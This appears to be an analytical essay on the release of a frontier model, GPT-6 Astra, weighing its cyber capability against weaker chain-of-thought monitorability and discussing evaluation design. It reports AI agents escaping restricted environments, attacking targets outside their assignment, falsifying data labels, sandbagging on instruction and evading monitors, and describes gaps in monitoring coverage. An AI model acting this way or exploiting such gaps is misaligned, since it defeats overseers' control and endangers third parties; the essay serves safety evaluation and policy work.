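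California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets no capability levels, but it requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The catastrophic risks it covers include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore does not cover a model whose reasoning has only become harder to read. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

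California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, also concerns past events. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Why separate judgements can understate the risk

Suppose a developer is planning its next model. It thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that the model will have a dangerous cyber capability, and a probability of 0.3 that monitoring will fail on it. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they tend to occur together, the probability is higher:

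P(both) = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the two probabilities and *r* is the correlation between the events. With a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, or 2.4 times as much. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

| | Monitoring works | Monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is not dangerous | 0.616 | 0.084 |
| Capability is dangerous | 0.084 | 0.216 |

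If the model is dangerous, monitoring now fails with a probability of 0.216 / 0.3, or 72%. A developer that planned for a 30% failure rate would be relying on its monitor in the cases where it usually fails. The error is proportionally larger for rare events. If each probability were 1%, the same correlation would make the combination about 60 times as likely as it would be if the two were independent.

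The 0.6 is invented, because too few models have comparable measurements of cyber skill and opacity to estimate the real figure. If the correlation were negative, judging the two properties separately would overstate the risk. The example also treats both properties as yes-or-no events, when each is a matter of degree, and it leaves out whether a person or the model itself would try to do harm.

The correlation is useful mainly before a model is tested. By September, OpenAI had measured both Astra's cyber skill and its monitorability, so it had little need to predict one from the other. For that decision, it was enough that Astra had both properties. Whether the two generally rise together matters more for the safeguards developers must prepare now for models they haven't trained yet.

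### The conditions of Astra's release

OpenAI began safeguarding Astra before its release, as the rules for the Critical threshold require. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber skill as reasons for concern. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It also encrypted saved versions of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

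OpenAI tries to limit misuse through refusals, classifiers that screen conversations, and control over who gets the most powerful features. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the prompts came from attacker models that had been told to beat earlier GPT models. But half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra was not tested only against attackers it had been trained on.

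An 8.5% failure rate is still high against someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one forbidden answer about 59% of the time. A real attacker would succeed less often, because the test left out OpenAI's classifiers and account bans.

OpenAI gave advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a scheme for vetted defenders. Without that access, defenders can do much less with Astra. They often write a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, and Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with its normal safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepts the limits will block some legitimate defensive work. On 5 November OpenAI announced a dedicated product, GPT-6 Cyber, according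 to its *Safety* newsroom.

None of these protections against misuse depends much on how readable Astra's reasoning is. Opacity matters more for the other risk, that the model does something nobody authorised. Vetting users does not prevent this, because a trusted defender's agent can still exceed its instructions, and under Daybreak Blue it does more offensive work and is less restrained by refusals.

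For this second route, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, both within the company and when customers use it. Constantin put the extra computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage of "all tool use" is also incomplete. OpenAI doesn't apply it in the Chat Completions programming interface, because a model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another interface, some requests have no lasting identifier. The monitor can raise an alert about these requests, but it can't connect them into one history or pause the work.

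Some evidence suggests that the monitoring is fast enough. OpenAI tested its upgraded system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system could have warned staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But many of those agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so the simulation is weaker evidence about a model that doesn't write down its reasons.

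### Better behaviour in exchange for weaker monitoring

OpenAI released Astra even though it is harder to monitor than Sol, because it judged Astra to be better behaved. This can be a reasonable trade. Suppose one model attempts serious misconduct 100 times and its monitor misses 10% of the attempts, while a better-behaved model attempts it 50 times and its monitor misses 20%. In both cases, ten attempts go unnoticed. But if the second model is also much better at hacking, each missed attempt by that model could do more damage.

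The trade also requires good evidence of behaviour, and the evidence conflicts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra mostly stayed within its limits. AISI simulated difficult cyber evaluations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. In a later report, AISI found that a pre-release Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have affected its behaviour. Still, these results make it hard to accept better alignment as a general substitute for monitoring.

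Some of the favourable evidence also depends on monitors that read Astra's chain of thought. If that text becomes less informative, developers lose both a safeguard and a way of checking the alignment that is supposed to replace it. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the system card. It said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

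On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, in October after internal tests of its behaviour, in which it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back.

The contrast with GPT-6 Astra suggests that alignment results decided whether each model was released. This fits OpenAI's approach, which relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training and increasingly on alignment as a model gets wider access. The GPT-6.1 Astra case also shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release over poor alignment results, but not that it would do so over poor monitorability alone. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model was better at evading chain-of-thought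 monitoring in some tests. Because OpenAI's limit is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the decline in monitorability stayed within it or OpenAI thought it had enough other evidence of alignment.

### Possible changes to the rules

A *joint trigger* would require stronger safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability and also falls below a set level of monitorability. A developer might have to restrict the model to isolated networks or have a person approve its riskier actions. A joint trigger would have changed little for Astra's cyber rating, which was already at the top level, but it could matter for models one level down. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the same family, at High and gave them the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Under a joint trigger, the choice of safeguards would also depend on how monitorable the two models are.

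A joint trigger would hinder defenders, who need capable models as much as attackers do. It would hinder them less if it restricted what an agent can do unsupervised and not what it can help with. A defender could still get a proof-of-concept exploit, but would have to run the agent in a sealed test environment. That would slow some work on live systems, where an agent sometimes has to act quickly.

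A minimum level of monitorability makes more sense if it applies only to models above a certain level of dangerous capability, which makes the rule a joint trigger again. Applying the minimum to every model would be simpler, but a small translation model that writes no reasoning would fail a minimum based on the chain of thought, even though it is harmless.

The minimum would also need a better measure than the usual score, g-mean². A monitor that catches 95% of bad runs and clears 65% of honest ones scores about 0.62. One that catches 65% and clears 95% gets the same score, though it misses seven times as many bad runs. It would be more useful to limit the share of bad runs missed at a fixed rate of false alarms, with the monitor seeing both reasoning and actions, as developers' monitors do in practice. If the monitor saw only the reasoning, a model whose actions are easy to check might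 fail just because it writes little.

Any published threshold gives developers a reason to game it. A developer could test a model at high effort, where it writes more, and sell it at low effort. The developer could also train the model to write whatever the test monitor rewards, which might make the reasoning less honest. Independent testers could reduce both problems by running unpublished tests at the settings customers use.

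Some of these measurements are expensive, so a general capability index would be useful for deciding early when to run them. OpenAI already does something similar. According to The Tribune, it monitors most workloads of models that it judges more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and every training run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Laws use a cruder measure, the amount of computing power used in training, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU and California depends on such legal thresholds. An index would be a poor basis for release decisions, because two models with the same overall score can differ in cyber skill and opacity. AISI has also seen cyber skill jump between saved versions of one model, so developers would have to recalculate the index during training.

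*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes a more flexible approach, in which developers would have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case could explain why a particular model's good behaviour makes up for weak monitoring, which a fixed threshold can't take into account. But the developer would be writing it under pressure to continue the run. A sensible compromise would be a joint trigger that a developer could override only with a safety case that outside reviewers had accepted.

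A company has little reason to adopt a strict rule alone if readable reasoning uses extra tokens or reduces performance and its rivals do without it. That is the argument for an industry standard. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI self-improvement, wrote that it is in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability", as The Stack reported. A shared bound would at least remove the advantage of falling below it, provided that every major developer joined and somebody could verify compliance.

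In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo will send six people for four months, and one of the four claims it will assess is that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable." It will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

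An industry standard would require similar access at every company, because testers can't compare the readability of reasoning they can't see. When AISI tested Astra through the interface for ordinary users, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

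## What co-occurrence means for safety evaluations

Developers test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and one way they check whether a result can be trusted is to read the model's reasoning. When that reasoning becomes harder to read, test results become harder to check and developers also lose a safeguard.

### When a low score is reassuring

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to fake, because a model can't produce a working exploit or a valid Lean proof by pretending. A low score is more ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, refuse the task, run out of time or *sandbag* (deliberately underperform). Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but this is reassuring only if Astra tried. The negative result did little harm, since OpenAI's own experts found the ability in a longer test.

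Testers can partly correct for refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical obstacles to making biological weapons. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%), but refused or only partly answered many of the others. Counting those as correct raises the score to 54 (90%). OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so Astra exceeds that level only with the correction. OpenAI uses the higher score to be cautious.

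Other low scores are harder to explain. One protein test presents five candidates, only one of which binds to the target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, while picking at random would score about 20%. Refusal probably isn't the cause, because a version of Astra trained not to refuse also scored zero. A plausible innocent explanation is that OpenAI hadn't told the models how many candidates bind, so Astra may have kept naming several or none. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some earlier saved versions had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had a single right answer.

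A tester would want to read Astra's reasoning to find out why it scored zero. They would also want to read it to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which a score alone doesn't reveal. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a tester who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the models.

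OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This finding concerns Astra's ability to sandbag when told to, not its tendency to do so. Astra's cyber scores were so much higher than Sol's that sandbagging could hardly have changed OpenAI's verdict. The danger is greater with a model that scores just below a threshold, where holding back slightly would change which safeguards it gets. Forkast describes the industry as turning to monitors that read only actions, but these would not help much here, because the only suspicious action is a wrong answer.

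### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that has it could deliberately underperform on tests, or behave well only while being tested.

OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo 54,218 internal coding tasks and looked for signs of evaluation awareness in their chains of thought. It found them in 9.6% of the tasks for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from several models. Some of the increase may come from the simulation, in which a language model imitated the responses of real tools. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked another model to tell Astra's redone runs from the originals. That model mistook the redone run for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

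Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tasks, and about 57% fewer on those where neither model showed signs of being aware of a test. If Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, its advantage should have been smaller on the second set. OpenAI later ran a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks with GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model in Astra's family. GPT-6 Sol showed awareness in 4.76% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra. It had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and leaving out the tasks with signs of awareness made almost no difference.

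But this method removes only the awareness that a model writes down. Astra often writes very little and may suspect a test without mentioning it, so 9.6% is best read as a minimum. If a later model mentioned being tested in only 3% of tasks, testers would not know whether it was less suspicious than Astra or wrote down fewer of its suspicions.

### Apollo's tests of deception

Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of Astra in six scenarios designed to bring out deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's reasoning showed it in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's 9.6%, probably because invented scenarios are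 easier to recognise as tests than replays of real work.

One scenario was a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data could harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. However, Astra sometimes repeated or failed to correct a false claim when questioned afterwards.

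Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given how often Astra recognised a test and how little time Apollo had. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, testers will see misbehaviour in 5% of them, which is below the true rate but still alarming. If it suspects a test in 99% of runs, they will see misbehaviour in 0.1% and may think the model is a hundred times safer than it is. Unless the model writes down its suspicions, testers won't be able to distinguish its results from those of a model that would misbehave in one real case in a thousand.

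Apollo's caution about judging Astra's general character is sensible, but the result on data labels is still some evidence. Sol falsified labels in 36% of runs and Astra in 0.17%. If Astra would falsify labels as often as Sol when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did, it must have suspected a test in more than 99% of the runs. That is about twice the rate at which it wrote of such suspicions across Apollo's scenarios. This is possible, but it is more likely that Astra is less inclined to falsify labels, at least in that scenario.

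### Attacks outside the assignment

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI had to consider this when it studied whether Astra stays within the limits of a cyber test.

The study followed an incident in AISI's own work. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, according to the AISI technical paper that Willison quotes. Some actions targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through outside software it depends on. The attempts failed, as far as AISI knows. AISI is unsure how far the model realised that it was dealing with real people.

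AISI then tested Astra in a similar, simulated situation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated the internet, so an attack couldn't harm anyone.

Astra attacked in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions therefore prevented nearly all the attacks, but the remaining two are harder to excuse because they went against those instructions.

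In a group of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce an attack, Astra's reasoning discussed the scope of the assignment every time, so it had not simply overlooked its limits. It often asked for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the reply as automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra was more careful than its predecessors in that respect, but it also attacked more often. Evaluators could see the request and the attack in the record of its actions, but they would need its reasoning to learn that it knew no person had answered.

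In its fuller report on 28 September, AISI put the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is more than double the earlier 12%. The focus on completed attacks can't explain the increase, since a stricter definition should lower the rate. The later tests ran with Astra's cyber classifiers off. If the classifiers were on in the earlier tests, they could have blocked some attacks. AISI may also have changed the scenarios or the instructions. Neither Help Net Security nor Punto Informatico gives a reason, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The comparison within the later test is more reliable, and it shows Astra attacking between four and five times as often as Sol.

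AISI considers the main limitation of these results to be that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. Astra sometimes correctly pointed out errors in its simulated surroundings. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is weak evidence of what it would do in the real world. But AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still attack real systems by mistake.

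Awareness of being tested could have made Astra look too good in Apollo's tests and too bad in AISI's, so testers can't correct for it by lowering every model's score.

### What outside testers could see

AISI and Apollo had to read Astra's reasoning to learn any of this, and outside testers can't count on having that access. Ordinary users of Astra's API get summaries instead of the raw text, and many summaries were missing in AISI's long cyber runs. AISI intends to monitor its cyber evaluations by reading such summaries, and it warned in OpenAI's system card that the gaps could undermine that monitoring.

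Suppose an agent mentions a forbidden plan at three points in a long run, and summaries are missing at random at the highest rate AISI found, 80%. The chance that the summaries of all three mentions are missing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The monitor would miss the plan in about half of these runs, even if it understood every summary it received.

The evaluators also had little time. Apollo had three days, and could see the chain of thought on only two of them. A typical successful run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, later took Astra 42.6 hours, almost all of those two days. A team could start many runs at once, but couldn't use the results of one batch to design the next. AISI also said that limited time had made its analysis of Astra's reasoning less thorough. It couldn't finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, so its findings on controllability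 and unwritten reasoning come from tasks without extended tool use. Evidence is therefore weakest for long cyber operations, where a monitoring failure could do the most damage.

### Whether mathematics can warn of cyber skill

If the three properties rise together, testers might be able to use one as an early warning of another. Astra seems to be an example, since its ten mathematical results came out on 1 August and OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber capability six days later.

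The announcements came six days apart, but Astra may have acquired both skills in the same weeks of training. OpenAI's cyber evaluations had been running for several days before the warning, and OpenAI hasn't said when Astra first solved the mathematical problems. Anthropic's results came out in the reverse order. Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated corporate network in April, and the company's best-known mathematical results came from July onwards.

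For a valid test of whether progress in mathematics predicts cyber skill, a forecaster would have to define the signal, the event and the time between them before seeing the results. The signal might be that a model solves at least two open Erdős conjectures, and the event that the same developer's next model completes Zero Energy within six months. Testers would then need to give both tests to many models from several developers, so that the dates reflect what each model could do and not when its developer chose to announce it. They would have to count false alarms, when mathematics improves and cyber skill doesn't, as well as cases where cyber skill improves without an earlier improvement in mathematics. The forecast should also do better than simpler ones based on a general capability index or on easier cyber tasks. Forecasts based on easier cyber tasks would be particularly hard to beat,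 because those tasks measure the skill being forecast.

One success is very weak evidence that a signal is reliable. If a signal has come before the event in every case so far, the lower limit of the usual 95% confidence interval for how often it does so is 2.5% after one case, 69% after ten and 83% after twenty. These figures do not account for false alarms.

Mathematics scores could be more useful for spotting cyber scores that look too low. Suppose the two skills correlate at 0.7 across models, as ordinary benchmarks typically do. A model two standard deviations above average in mathematics should then be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in cyber, and 95% of such models would fall between 0 and 2.8. So if one of the best mathematical models did no better than average on a cyber test, testers would have a reason to check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They couldn't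 assume it, because Astra's flat biology scores show that abilities can diverge for other reasons.

A warning sign of opacity may be easier to find. OpenAI treats CoT controllability as an early sign that a model is getting better at hiding its reasoning, and a comparison of two of its models gives this idea some support. GPT-6 Sol followed the rules for its chain of thought in 23.2% of cases, against 60.9% for Astra in chains of the same length, and it did not evade monitoring in one test where Astra did. But the two models have similar training as well as the same developer, so the comparison can't establish how much warning controllability would give in other models.

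### A joint evaluation of one model

Measuring all three properties together is better than predicting one from another. The published results for Astra don't quite do this, because the mathematics results came from an internal version and the cyber results from a version with special access. A joint evaluation would use a single checkpoint for all three measurements, with the tools and effort settings that customers get. Testers would also need a version trained not to refuse, so they could distinguish refusal from inability.

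The most informative part would be running the same tasks with and without written reasoning. Suppose an older model can do 60 of 100 short cyber tasks with written reasoning and 5 without, while a newer model can do 80 and 20. The number of tasks done without written reasoning has then risen from a twelfth to a quarter of the number done with it. This comparison directly measures how well a model carries out cyber tasks silently, which a no-CoT horizon for competition mathematics does not. Testers would have to score commands and their results separately from reasoning, because an agent can use those commands and results as working memory.

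| Part of the evaluation | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint for every test | Whether the three properties exist in the same model, and not only in related versions |
| A version that does not refuse | Low scores that come from refusal |
| New software flaws and unsolved mathematical problems | High scores that come from remembered answers |
| The same tasks with and without written reasoning | Dangerous work that the model can do silently |
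| Planted misconduct with a known answer, with monitors that see reasoning, actions or both | Which kinds of misconduct a monitor would miss |
| Checks of effort that don't use the chain of thought | Sandbagging that the model doesn't write about |
| Replays of real work alongside invented scenarios | Behaviour that changes when the model suspects a test |

The checks of whether a model is really trying are the least developed part. One option is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few correct solutions. A handful of examples can't teach a model to exploit browsers, so a large jump in its score would suggest that it already had the skill. Another is to tell the model in half the runs, chosen at random, that a high score will lead to tighter restrictions. If it does worse in those runs, it is probably adjusting its score on purpose. Testers can also look for a model that fails easy tasks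 while solving harder ones of the same kind, or monitor the model's internal states. A model that sandbags carefully might get past any one of these checks, so it would make sense to use several. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team looks for problems that another has built into models.

Retraining a copy and reading internal states both require access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have. The developer would have to run those checks under supervision or let the testers run them on the developer's machines.

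Running the model would cost relatively little. Twelve attempts by Astra at Zero Energy would cost about $5,000, at $429 for a typical successful run. One attempt at each of the 68 Erdős conjectures would cost at most $20,400 under Epoch's limit of $300 each. Running everything twice, with and without written reasoning, would cost around $50,000. New tasks are much harder to get. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by the end of October. Testers could make a set last longer by keeping it secret, but then other researchers couldn't check whether the tasks were sound.
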